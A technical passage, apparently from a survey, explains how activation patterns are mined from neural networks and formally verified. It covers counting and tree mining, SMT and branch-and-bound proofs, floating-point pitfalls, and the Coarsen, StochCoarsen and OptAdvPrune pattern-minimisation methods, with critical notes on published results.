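| 2 (1,032) | 997 / 22 | 792 / 4 | 261 / 1 | 43 / 0 |
| 3 (1,010) | 980 / 13 | 787 / 2 | 320 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| 4 (982) | 959 / 25 | 766 / 3 | 259 / 0 | 76 / 0 |
| 5 (892) | 874 / 32 | 677 / 1 | 226 / 0 | 24 / 0 |
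| 6 (958) | 937 / 26 | 726 / 4 | 200 / 0 | 45 / 0 |
| 7 (1,028) | 1,003 / 28 | 809 / 2 | 357 / 0 | 144 / 0 |
| 8 (974) | 941 / 22 | 696 / 3 | 192 / 0 | 44 / 0 |
| 9 (1,009) | 967 / 12 | 828 / 4 | 277 / 0 | 73 / 0 |
| All (10,000) | 9,749 / 208 | 7,815 / 24 | 2,924 / 1 | 778 / 0 |

Lowering δ from 1.00 to 0.99 removes nearly nine tenths of the wrong matches and a fifth of the right ones. Below 0.99, few wrong matches are left to remove, and coverage falls to 29% at 0.95 and 8% at 0.90. The paper's abstract reports that a verifiable pattern covers 84% of MNIST's data. That figure is for the digit 1, which has the highest coverage at δ = 0.99. The average across digits is 78%, and the lowest is 71%, for the digit 8.

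The method can also fail to find a pattern. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Geng and colleagues report that no pattern exists at δ = 1.00, presumably because no neuron has the same state for every photograph in a class. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) suggests that how a network is trained affects how consistent its neurons' states are. It measures how often each neuron in an image classifier takes the higher of two states across CIFAR-10's deer photographs. These shares cluster near 0 and 1 in a network trained to produce stable binary values, but not in an ordinary network. The comparison is only indirect evidence about whether neurons are on or off, because the ordinary network's cutoffs were set to match the other network's mix of states, not at zero.

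### Why coverage falls below δ

The counting method applies δ to each neuron separately, and the examples that disagree can differ from neuron to neuron. Coverage can therefore be only 78% at δ = 0.99, even though the formal definition in the 2022 paper requires a share δ of the class's training examples to produce the whole pattern.

The six-neuron network that Geng and colleagues trained on 20 points shows how this happens. The ten points in its second class have three signatures:

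| Points | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | on | on | off | off | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | off | on | off |
| 1 | on | on | off | off | on | on |

At δ = 1.00 the pattern fixes neurons 2 to 5, and all ten points produce it. At δ = 0.90 the pattern also fixes neuron 6 as off, because it is off for nine points, and those nine produce the new pattern. At δ = 0.80 the pattern also fixes neuron 1 as on, because it is on for eight points. Neuron 1 is off for two points and neuron 6 is on for a third, so only seven of the ten points produce the whole pattern, although at least eight match it on each neuron.

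Coverage can fall with every neuron the pattern fixes. If each of k neurons matches the pattern on a share δ of the inputs, the full pattern is guaranteed to cover only a share 1 − k(1 − δ) of them. At δ = 0.99, this guarantee falls to zero with 100 neurons. If every neuron matched on exactly 99% of inputs and the mismatches were independent, 25 neurons would reduce coverage to about 78%.

The definition and the method agree only at δ = 1.00, where every training example must produce the pattern. At that setting, about 2.5% of test images fail to produce it because they were not in the training data.

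Geng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their method is approximate and leave a more precise one to future work. The definition would be harder to implement directly because it concerns combinations of neurons and because many patterns satisfy it, including the empty one. In 2024, Geng and colleagues instead redefined δ as the threshold for a vote on each neuron, which is how the method had already used it. A threshold of 0.99 therefore does not determine coverage, which has to be measured separately.

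### Many rules or one pattern

The two methods choose neurons differently in the small network. All three of its class 1 inputs switch N₁₁ and N₂₁ on and N₂₂ off, so counting at δ = 1.00 gives {N₁₁ on, N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off}. This pattern covers the whole class and guarantees class 1, although N₂₁ on would be enough by itself. A tree would stop after one neuron in the second layer, possibly the wrong one.

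Counting uses only data from the class in question, so a neuron that is on for every image of every digit joins all ten patterns even though it doesn't help distinguish the digits. A tree never uses such a neuron, because splitting on it separates nothing. This helps explain why the 2024 paper calls mined patterns "overly refined", but the extra neurons also make exceptions less likely. Trees tend to produce short patterns, which cover larger regions that are more likely to contain inputs unlike any in the data.

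Two patterns from the same tree never overlap, because at least one neuron is on in one pattern and off in the other. Patterns found by counting can overlap, so one image can match the patterns of two digits. Trees usually learn from the network's predictions, while counting groups images by the dataset's labels, so images that the network misclassifies still help determine the pattern of their true class.

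If a solver finds an exception to one rule from a tree, there are usually many other rules to try. Counting produces only one candidate per class, and the main way to deal with an exception is to lower δ, which quickly reduces coverage.

### From patterns to logic rules

Some newer methods combine the two ideas. NEUROLOGIC, which Geng and colleagues presented in 2025, begins with one class and one layer. For each neuron it looks for the threshold t that maximizes

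The purity of a threshold t is the share of the class with a value of at least t plus the share of the other classes with a value below t.

A neuron that separates the class perfectly scores 2, and one that gives no information about the class scores about 1. Unlike counting, this score depends on the other classes. The method keeps the highest-scoring neurons and records which of them reach their thresholds on each example of the class. Each distinct record is an activation pattern with thresholds in place of on and off. Joining the records with "or" gives a rule that covers every training example of the class, though examples of other classes may match it too. A decision tree then shortens the rule.

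Geng and colleagues tested this on DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. They kept 15 neurons per class, and in the last layer the tree produced 114 patterns, averaging four to six conditions each. Used as a classifier, these rules were right on 80.58% of test tweets, compared with 80.59% for the model. Rules from the first layer were right on only 39%. Even with nearly equal accuracy, the last-layer rules and the model can be wrong about different tweets. The paper measures agreement directly on four small benchmarks, where the rules match the network's output on 90% to 93% of inputs.

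Other methods adapt the states to different kinds of network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, which works on image classifiers that scan a picture with small filters called kernels. It learns rules with exceptions from the kernels in the last scanning layer, such as "the picture shows a kitchen if kernel 54 is active and kernel 3 isn't". Training the network so that only a few kernels respond strongly to each class often makes these rule sets more than 60% smaller. *LogicXGNN* (2025) is for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. Each of its basic conditions combines an on/off state with the shape of the graph around a node, so the same shape can count as two different conditions.

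Rules can also predict features instead of classes. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) replicates a version of the tree method in which people label images by whether some feature is present, and the tree predicts the feature from neuron values.

Other methods start from full signatures. *REALM* (2026) groups them into a smaller number of "regimes" and fits a simple model to each. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) collects all the signatures that images of one digit produce and describes them with polynomials, so questions about patterns become algebra problems.

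*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) predicts signatures from summary statistics. It fits a normal distribution to each digit's training images, using their mean and covariance, and estimates which signatures are most probable under that distribution. It then checks how many test images have a signature on the predicted list, using an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. A longer list covers more test images but is less strict, the same trade-off that δ controls in counting.

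## How does a solver prove that a pattern guarantees an output?

Decision trees and counting only describe the inputs in a dataset. To prove that a pattern σ guarantees an output property P, a solver searches all possible inputs for an exception, which is an input X with

> σ(X) and not P(F(X)).

If no exception exists, σ guarantees P. Verification tools report "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) when they prove this and "satisfiable" (SAT) when they find an exception. A tool can also run out of time, which leaves the question open.

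If P is "class c scores highest", an input that produces the pattern is an exception when any other class scores higher than c. Geng and colleagues and the Prophecy tool both check the other classes one at a time, so an MNIST pattern for the digit 5 takes nine queries. In the first query, the solver searches for an input that produces the pattern and scores higher for 0 than for 5. In the second, it does the same for 1, and so on. The pattern guarantees a 5 only if all nine queries are UNSAT, but each UNSAT result rules out one wrong digit.

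Prophecy's queries test whether another class can score strictly higher than the predicted one, so they don't rule out ties. In the small network, {N₂₂ off} would pass this test even though the classes tie on some inputs that satisfy the pattern. Exact ties are rare in trained networks, so this seldom matters.

### Turning neurons into linear constraints

Write s for a neuron's weighted sum and v = ReLU(s) for its value. If the pattern fixes the neuron, the solver can replace the ReLU constraint with two linear ones:

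| State in the pattern | Equation | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| on | v = s | s ≥ 0 |
| off | v = 0 | s ≤ 0 |

Geng and colleagues encode patterns this way in Marabou, with little or no change to the solver. Gopinath and colleagues had to modify Reluplex for their 2019 experiments so that it could constrain neurons in the middle of a network. The inequality for "on" also allows s = 0, where the neuron is off, so the solver checks a slightly larger region than the pattern's. A proof for the larger region still covers the pattern, but an exception with s = 0 may lie outside the pattern.

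A complete activation signature fixes every ReLU as on or off, which leaves a linear program. The input (1, −1) has the signature on, off, on, off, so y₁ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = −0.5(x₁ − x₂). Class 2 can only score higher if x₁ − x₂ is negative, but it can't be negative when N₁₁ is on, so the query is UNSAT. Linear programming solvers find contradictions like this efficiently, even with thousands of neurons.

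### Free neurons and case splits

A free neuron could follow either row of the table, so the solver can try both, which is called a case split. With k free neurons, this could require 2ᵏ linear programs. Most of a modern verifier's work is avoiding these splits.

Solvers mainly use bound propagation. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the solver works through the layers, calculating a lower and an upper bound for each neuron's sum. If the lower bound is above zero, the neuron is on throughout the region, and if the upper bound is zero or less, it is off throughout. Either way, the neuron is stable and needs no split. The pattern {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off} fixes two neurons, and the bounds show that the other two are stable, so its proof needs no splits.

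The pattern {N₂₁ on} takes more work. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sums in N₁₁ and N₁₂ can then be anywhere from −2 to 2, and simple bounds put the sum in N₂₂ between −1 and 0.2. All three free neurons are unstable, which could mean eight cases, but splitting on N₂₂ leaves only two:

- If N₂₂ is off, y₁ equals N₂₁, which is positive, and y₂ equals −N₂₁, so class 1 wins.
- If N₂₂ is on, the constraints contradict each other, because N₂₁ and N₂₂ can never both be on.

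A solver that split on N₁₁ first would need a further split to finish, so the order matters.

Before splitting, a solver usually tries a relaxation, which encloses the ReLU between straight lines. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes the usual relaxation. If a neuron's sum lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u, the neuron's value can't be above the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For N₁₂, with bounds of −2 and 2, that line allows a value of 1 when the sum is 0, although the true value is 0. If the relaxed problem has no exception, neither does the real one. If the relaxed problem does have an exception, it may exist only because of the gap between the lines, and the solver has to tighten its bounds or split. A neuron in a known state has no gap, because its upper and lower lines coincide. Fixing more neurons therefore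 helps a proof by shrinking the region and making the solver's estimates more accurate.

Combining bounding with splitting is called branch and bound. After a few splits, each subproblem has some neurons on, some off and the rest undecided. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) defines its verifier's subproblems this way, as partial assignments of ReLU states. Each subproblem is therefore an activation pattern, and proving a mined pattern amounts to starting partway down the search tree.

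### Why some patterns are hard to check

Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can verify every ReLU network efficiently. The same limit applies to pattern queries, because a pattern query can encode a logic puzzle.

Take a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must be true at once. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies such a formula is a standard NP-complete problem. We can build a network with one input x per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and a single hidden layer:

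- Two neurons per variable, ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x − 1), are both off exactly when x lies between 0 and 1. The pattern fixes them as off and leaves every other neuron free.
- Two more neurons per variable give ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), the distance from x to ½. Within the allowed range, it reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1.
- One neuron per clause gives 1 − ReLU(1 − t), where t adds x for each plain variable in the clause and 1 − x for each negated one. This is never more than 1. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, it equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.

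The score of class 2 is the sum of all the distances and clause values, and the score of class 1 is what that sum would be if every term were at its maximum. Class 2 can tie only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So the pattern guarantees class 1 exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, and a fast method for checking any pattern would also quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied.

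This is a worst case, and trained networks don't usually encode logic puzzles, but the growth can also occur in practice. When Li and colleagues gave each undecided neuron its own yes/no variable and solved the problem exactly by integer programming, running times grew exponentially with the number of variables.

### What happens when a proof fails

When the solver returns SAT, it also returns a counterexample, an input that fits the pattern but gets a different output. Gopinath and colleagues show several such images from their MNIST experiments next to the originals. Each image is close to its original and produces the same pattern but is classified differently, so they treat such images as potential adversarial examples.

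They then strengthen the pattern and try again. They first fix every neuron in the layer on which the supporting inputs agree, the step that restored {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off} earlier. If the proof still fails, they choose one supporting input and fix the whole layer to its states. If that fails too, they discard the pattern. The first step doesn't reduce the support, since every supporting input already has the added states. The second step can reduce it a lot, because an input that differs from the chosen one in a single neuron no longer counts.

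Neither step uses the exception, so the stronger pattern may still include it. Suppose again that (4, 3) is missing from the small network's data and the mined pattern is {N₁₁ on}, with (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) as support. The solver returns (4, 3) as an exception. N₁₂ is on for some of the supporting inputs and off for others, so the first step adds nothing. In the second step, choosing (0, −1) gives {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off}, which the solver can prove. Choosing (1, 0) gives {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ on}, which (4, 3) also produces, so the method would discard the pattern. Gopinath and colleagues mention the alternative of adding the exception to the dataset and learning a new tree, but warn that this could take too many solver calls.

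The large layer 5 pattern for ACAS Xu, with its support of 109,417 inputs, needed two rounds of strengthening. It then fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, and Reluplex proved it within 5 minutes. That support belongs to the pattern they mined. They give no figure for the stricter one they proved, which could be much lower if they used the second step. (As they describe that step, it would have fixed all 50 neurons.)

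The 3,600 closed patterns beneath it took about a minute each, or about 60 hours in total. Each one left only the 50 neurons in the last hidden layer free. They came from 5,532 of the 109,417 inputs, about one and a half inputs per pattern. For other closed patterns with high support, the solver found no proof after 12 hours. Gopinath and colleagues also computed boxes for those and had aviation experts look at some of the resulting rules. The experts' approval is evidence that a rule is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the network follows the rule everywhere in the box.

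Geng and colleagues do not use a strengthening loop, but lowering δ has a similar effect. On a network with four layers of 256 neurons, they used Marabou to check the pattern for the digit 1 with δ = 0.99. All nine queries, one for each rival digit, were UNSAT within the 10-minute limit, and the inputs were not restricted to images near a known 1. With the looser pattern at δ = 1.00, Marabou excluded only two of the nine rivals, even when the inputs were restricted to images within 0.2 per pixel of a particular 1.

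They also checked whether patterns for different digits overlap, using a query that leaves out the output property and looks for an input that produces both patterns. At δ = 0.99, no two patterns overlap. Some pairs can't overlap because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off, and Marabou proved the rest. At δ = 1.00, they could construct an input for every pair. Since an input can't have two highest-scoring classes, two overlapping patterns can't both guarantee their own digits. So at least nine of the ten patterns at δ = 1.00 don't guarantee their digit, even though every training image of a digit produces that digit's pattern.

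### What Prophecy's proofs cover

The current version of Prophecy narrows the region differently when a proof fails. Its "prove" command takes the rule with the most support for a class and collects the training inputs that satisfy it. Among those inputs, it records the lowest and highest value of each input variable and of each neuron in the rule's layer. Gopinath and colleagues then give Marabou up to three rounds:

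1. Every input variable and every neuron in the layer can take any value in its recorded range.
2. The input variables keep their ranges, but the layer's neurons must take exactly the values they have for one chosen supporting input.
3. The input variables must match that supporting input too.

When Marabou excludes a rival, that rival drops out. Any that remain go on to the next round.

In the procedure Gopinath and colleagues published, a first-round proof covers only inputs that lie inside the input box and also give layer values inside the layer's box. The boxes' ranges come from the supporting inputs, and other inputs can satisfy the rule outside those ranges. The first round therefore checks less than the rule's entire region, although they describe it as an attempt to prove the rule on all of it.

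In the small network, with (4, 3) missing from the data, the supporting inputs for {N₁₁ on} have x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 0. Their values of N₁₁ range from 1 to 2, and their values of N₁₂ from 0 to 1. Within those ranges, the sum in N₂₁ is at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the sum in N₂₂ is at most −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. Class 1 therefore always wins, and the first round succeeds. The proof is correct for the box, but the rule {N₁₁ on} doesn't guarantee class 1 for every input, as (4, 3) shows.

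The other two rounds prove almost nothing. In a feed-forward network, the values of one complete layer determine everything after it. The second round sets the layer's values to those of a supporting input, so the output must match that input's output, which already has the right class. The third round checks a single input, which amounts to running the network once. Gopinath and colleagues point out that the last round always succeeds, so the procedure always terminates. It therefore succeeds for every rule, true or false, and the result is informative only if it came from the first round.

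The paper gives proof times for two MNIST rules. Marabou took 15 seconds to prove the rule for 5 in the first round. That rule nearly restates the prediction, so most of the work was trivial. For every rival digit except 9, the rule caps the score below its minimum score for 5, so eight of the nine queries are contradictory before the solver uses any of the network's weights. Only the query for 9 could require reasoning about the network, and it wouldn't if the recorded ranges of the scores for 5 and 9 don't overlap.

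The rule for 2 is a better test, because it applies to the layer before the scores. In the first round, Marabou excluded the digits 4 to 9 and timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes. It established that no input in the box scores higher for any digit from 4 to 9 than for 2. It doesn't guarantee a 2, since 0, 1 or 3 could still score highest.

A solver can't directly check the rules for accurate airfoil noise estimates, because accuracy depends on the true values. Gopinath and colleagues instead check that the estimate stays within the range of outputs for the training inputs that support the rule, widened at each end by the network's average error. This check would catch extreme estimates, but an estimate within the range can still be wrong for its input.

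### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. The field's annual contest runs every tool on hardware of equal cost, awards 10 points for each correct answer and deducts 150 for each wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Marabou, the solver used for most of the pattern proofs described here, wasn't among the seven.

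α,β-CROWN runs bound propagation on graphics processors. One of its components, β-CROWN, feeds the on/off conditions from case splits into the bounds, which is also what a pattern query needs. Davis and colleagues ran the tool on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. With six minutes per query, it settled 112 of 200 queries on CIFAR-100 and up to 130 of 200 on Tiny ImageNet, counting both proofs and counterexamples. For this kind of problem, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, put the current limit at a few million neurons.

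Those are robustness queries, where the inputs stay close to one image. Patterns are harder. Davis and colleagues also tested Marabou on 235 queries based on NAPs, with 30 minutes for each, and compared different ways of choosing which neuron to split on:

| Queries | Total | Fewest settled | Most settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 19 | 47 |
| MNIST robustness, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 298 |
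| MNIST robustness, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 240 | 254 |

Even the best method settled only 20% of the NAP queries, compared with about half of the robustness queries on the larger MNIST network. The NAP queries it settled took 3.7 seconds on average, so a harder query may well not finish.

The likely reason is the region's width. Around a single image, each neuron's sum can vary only a little, so many neurons are stable from the start. A pattern region can stretch across the whole input space, so bound propagation begins with wide bounds, and the neurons that the pattern leaves free tend to stay unstable. This may also explain why the pattern for 1 was provable at δ = 0.99 but not at δ = 1.00, since the δ = 0.99 pattern leaves fewer neurons free.

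Better methods help somewhat. Testing several possible splits before choosing one raised the number of settled NAP queries from 30 to 47. Shmuel and Katz added bounds that link several neurons at once, and their version of Marabou solved 49% more MNIST robustness queries than the standard version. Davis and colleagues didn't run α,β-CROWN on the NAP queries, so their results don't show how much a faster verifier would help.

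### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

All these proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. The default is usually a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. Manino and colleagues warn that the resulting differences are large enough to invalidate many proofs from neural network verifiers.

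Rounding can change a neuron's state as well as the scores. Suppose a neuron adds 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000. The exact sum is 1, so the neuron is on. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding the first two numbers gives 100,000,000 again, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Adding the third then gives zero, and the neuron is off. Adding the two large numbers first would give 1, and the order of addition depends on the hardware and software. These numbers are extreme, but smaller rounding errors can also change the state of a neuron whose sum is close to zero. An input can therefore produce a pattern on one machine and not on another, or produce it in practice but not in the real-number model that the solver checked.

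A proof could account for rounding by requiring the score for class c to exceed every other score by more than the largest possible rounding error, and by including inputs that narrowly miss the pattern. Both changes make the query harder to solve, and the pattern proofs described here don't include them.

Verifiers also use floating-point arithmetic. α,β-CROWN works in 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, while PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding, so its bounds always contain the true result. The contest checks a counterexample by running the network on it. There is no such simple test for a proof, so Kaulen and colleagues accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

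The most direct solution would be to verify the code that actually runs. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the pieces and a wrong answer for 3%, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

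## How few neurons does a proved pattern need?

At δ = 0.99, counting produces a pattern for the digit 0 that fixes 751 of an MNIST network's 1,024 neurons. A proof may not need all those conditions. Removing the unnecessary ones gives a pattern that covers at least as many inputs and leaves people fewer conditions to interpret. Geng and colleagues (2024) also hope that the remaining neurons show what the network's robust predictions depend on.

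Shrinking a pattern takes many solver calls. The calls tend to get harder as the pattern shrinks, because the solver may have to split on each freed neuron.

### Minimal doesn't mean smallest

A pattern is minimal if its guarantee needs all its neurons, but a minimal pattern isn't always the smallest. In the small network described earlier, the signature of (1, −1) is {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off, N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off}. It contains 16 patterns, counting itself and the empty one. Ten of them guarantee class 1, and two of those are minimal: {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off}, which has two neurons, and {N₂₁ on}, which has one.

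An earlier version of the paper by Geng and colleagues includes a search that finds the smallest pattern. It tries each neuron of the mined pattern alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on until the solver proves one. For n neurons, this can take 2ⁿ − 1 solver calls, or about 5 × 10³⁰ for a pattern of 102 neurons. Practical methods therefore find only a minimal pattern, or one that is smaller than the mined pattern.

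### Freeing layers, then neurons

In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues shrank patterns with a greedy method that starts from a single input:

1. Take the activation signature of an input whose output has the property P.
2. Ask the solver whether the signature guarantees P. If it doesn't, return the signature with P added as an extra condition.
3. Free the whole last hidden layer and ask again. If the guarantee still holds, free the layer before it too, and keep going backwards. The first layer that breaks the guarantee is the critical layer.
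4. Restore the critical layer, then free its neurons one at a time, putting back each one that the guarantee needs.

For the input (1, −1), the signature guarantees class 1, and so does the pattern without layer 2. Removing layer 1 as well leaves the empty pattern, which guarantees nothing, so layer 1 is critical. Removing either neuron in that layer breaks the guarantee, so the method returns {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off} after five solver calls.

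For a network with n layers of at most m neurons each, the method makes at most n + m calls. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, so it needs fewer than 60 calls.

The method is fast because it considers only closed patterns, whose regions are convex. It always keeps every neuron in the layers before the critical one. In a fully connected network, no closed pattern that fixes only some of the result's neurons can work. If such a pattern fixes a neuron in the critical layer, it must also fix all the earlier layers, and patterns of that kind were already ruled out in step 4. If it fixes no neuron in that layer, it is at least as loose as the pattern that failed in step 3. The method can't find {N₂₁ on}, because that pattern isn't closed.

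On the MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons, the proved patterns fix anywhere from 11 neurons to all 100, the full signature. The number of neurons is a poor guide to how many images a pattern covers. One pattern for the digit 6 and one for the digit 2 fix the same 11 neurons (all ten in layer 1 and one in layer 2), presumably in different states, but the first has a support of 3,904 images and the second has a support of 4.

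### Trying every neuron once

Coarsen, the simplest method in the paper by Geng and colleagues, starts from the pattern that counting produces for a whole class. If the solver can't prove that pattern, Coarsen stops. Otherwise, it frees the fixed neurons one at a time, calling the solver after each. If the proof succeeds, the neuron stays free. If not, Coarsen fixes it again. Coarsen can free any neuron in any layer, so the resulting pattern needn't be closed.

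One pass might not seem enough, since a neuron that the method had to keep early on could become unnecessary after other neurons have gone. Monotonicity rules this out. Liang, Tripp and Naik (2011), in *Learning Minimal Abstractions*, gave the argument for an algorithm that simplifies program analyses in the same way:

1. Suppose the final pattern F still fixes neuron j. When the method tested j, it had some pattern Q, and Q without j had an exception.
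2. After that test the method only freed neurons, so F fixes no neuron that Q left free.
3. F without j is therefore at least as loose as Q without j, and the same exception satisfies it. So F needs j.

Freeing j together with other neurons gives an even looser pattern, which has the same exception.

The minimal pattern Coarsen finds depends on the order in which it tests the neurons. If it starts from the signature of (1, −1) and tests layer 1 first, it frees N₁₁ and N₁₂, has to keep N₂₁, and frees N₂₂, leaving {N₂₁ on}. If it tests layer 2 first, it ends with {N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off}.

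### Freeing many neurons at once

Coarsen needs one solver call for every neuron in the mined pattern. StochCoarsen, which Geng and colleagues adapted from a second algorithm by Liang and colleagues, tries to free several neurons per call. It keeps each fixed neuron with probability θ, frees the rest, and runs the solver on the resulting pattern. If the proof succeeds, it continues from the smaller pattern; otherwise it draws a new sample from the current one. It stops when the pattern reaches a target size s.

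The best θ balances two costs. Suppose the mined pattern has N neurons and contains a minimal pattern of s neurons.

- A sample keeps all s of them with probability θˢ, and the solver can then prove it. Finding a provable sample therefore takes at most 1/θˢ calls on average.
- Each success keeps about a share θ of the surplus neurons. Cutting the surplus from roughly N to roughly 1 takes about ln N / ln(1/θ) successes.

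The expected number of calls is about the product of the two:

> (1/θ)ˢ · ln N / ln(1/θ)

A low θ makes success too rare. With θ = ½ and s = 31, one success could take about two billion samples. A θ very close to 1 frees almost no neurons per success. The best θ minimizes xˢ / ln x, where x = 1/θ. The derivative is zero when s · ln x = 1, so θ = e^(−1/s). A sample then succeeds with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%, and the expected number of calls is about e · s · ln N, which is of order s log N. For s = 31, θ is about 0.97, so each successful sample frees about 3% of the neurons.

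Nobody knows s in advance, so the method can adjust θ as it runs. It lowers θ after a success and raises it after a failure, aiming for the same success rate of 1/e.

This formula gives fewer calls than Coarsen only if s is much smaller than N. In the program analyses that Liang and colleagues studied, a proof needed only 0.4% to 2.3% of the components. For a reduction from 102 neurons to 31, the formula gives about 390 calls, while Coarsen needs 102.

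The QuickXPlain algorithm could also free many neurons at once, without random sampling. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) explains this method, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 and which works for any property that a set keeps when it gains elements. Applied to patterns, it would split the fixed neurons into two halves and check whether fixing only the first half is enough. If so, it would free the second half after a single call. If not, it would find which neurons in the second half are needed for the proof while the first half stays fixed, and then which neurons in the first half are needed alongside those. It would search each half by splitting it again in the same way.

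On the signature of (1, −1), one call shows that layer 1 is enough, and two more show that the proof needs both neurons in that layer. The result is always minimal, and the method doesn't require knowing s. Geng and colleagues don't compare their methods with this one.

### Letting adversarial examples choose

OptAdvPrune, the third method of Geng and colleagues, picks neurons before it calls the solver at all. It uses adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to an input that make a network misclassify it:

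1. Attack each input in a dataset to get a set of misclassified examples.
2. Compare the neuron states in each example with the mined pattern, and list every fixed neuron whose state differs.
3. Keep the listed neurons, free all the others, and ask the solver for a proof.
4. If the proof fails, generate more adversarial examples, add the neurons they point to, and try again.

A pattern can guarantee a class only if it excludes every input that the network assigns to another class. To exclude a particular adversarial example, it has to fix at least one neuron on which the example and the mined pattern differ. If they differ on only one neuron, the pattern must include that neuron. If they differ on several, the example doesn't show which are needed, so OptAdvPrune keeps them all.

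OptAdvPrune can keep far more neurons than necessary. For example, suppose it starts from the signature of (1, −1), with (4, 3) and (−1, 0) as the adversarial examples. The first differs from the signature on N₁₂, N₂₁ and N₂₂, and the second on N₁₁ and N₂₁, so OptAdvPrune would keep all four neurons. But both examples differ on N₂₁, so fixing it alone excludes them both, and {N₂₁ on} does guarantee class 1. OptAdvPrune doesn't check for such overlaps, and its list of neurons can only grow as it adds examples.

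Its advantage is that steps 1 and 2 work on networks too large for a solver. Geng and colleagues also ran them on VGG-19, a large image classifier, but couldn't prove the resulting patterns.

### Pattern sizes and solver calls

Geng and colleagues tested their three methods on two networks. One has four layers of 32 neurons and assigns one of two labels to each case in a breast cancer dataset. The other is the MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons. The mined patterns come from counting, with δ = 0.95 for breast cancer and 0.99 for MNIST. Each cell in the table gives the pattern's size, with the number of solver calls in brackets.

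| Class | Mined pattern | Coarsen | StochCoarsen | OptAdvPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | 102 | 31 (102) | 42 (47) | 61 (1) |
| Breast cancer, label 1 | 93 | 32 (93) | 45 (41) | 54 (3) |
| MNIST, digit 0 | 751 | 480 (751) | 532 (33) | 618 (15) |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 745 | 491 (745) | 559 (27) | 630 (18) |
| MNIST, digit 4 | 712 | 506 (712) | 562 (25) | 699 (21) |

Coarsen removes about two thirds of the neurons from the breast cancer patterns, but only 29% to 36% from the MNIST patterns. The abstract's claim that minimal patterns use "far fewer neurons" therefore fits the breast cancer network better. Even after shrinking, the pattern for the digit 0 fixes nearly half of the MNIST network's neurons.

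The paper's appendix covers the other seven digits, but six of them have exactly the same pattern sizes and call counts as 0, 1 or 4. For example, the figures for 2 and 7 match those for 0. This looks like a copying error, so only the three digits in the main text are usable.

Coarsen's patterns may not be minimal, because each Marabou query was limited to five minutes. When a query timed out, Coarsen kept the neuron in the pattern, even though it might not have been necessary for the proof. Geng and colleagues don't report how often this happened. It may have been common, since Marabou left most pattern queries unresolved in later tests by Davis and colleagues, even with a longer time limit.

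A timeout also undermines the argument that one pass is enough, because that argument relies on an exception that carries over to looser patterns, and a timeout doesn't produce one. A second pass, a longer time limit or a faster solver might free more neurons, so the smallest pattern that would work has at most 480 neurons. Raising the time limit would add to an already long run, since 751 calls of five minutes each take nearly 63 hours.

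StochCoarsen appears to need far fewer calls than Coarsen, but its call counts leave out a step. The algorithm by Liang and colleagues tests components one at a time once at most s + 1 remain, which ensures a minimal result. The published pseudocode for StochCoarsen omits this step and returns the pattern when it reaches the target size. The paper states a theorem that this pattern is minimal, but the pseudocode only guarantees that the solver has proved it.

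We could get a minimal pattern by running Coarsen on StochCoarsen's result, but this would lose most of the saving in calls. For breast cancer label 0, it would take another 42 calls, for a total of 89 instead of 102. For the digit 0, it would take another 532, for a total of 565 instead of 751. StochCoarsen is still useful for finding a looser proved pattern when minimality doesn't matter.

Unless the experiment departed from the published method, StochCoarsen's speed on MNIST implies that many different sets of the network's neurons are enough for a proof. If the 480 neurons that Coarsen kept for the digit 0 were the only minimal pattern, a sample could succeed only by keeping all 480. Even with the best θ, StochCoarsen would then free about one neuron every five calls. It would free about seven in 33 calls, but it actually freed 219.

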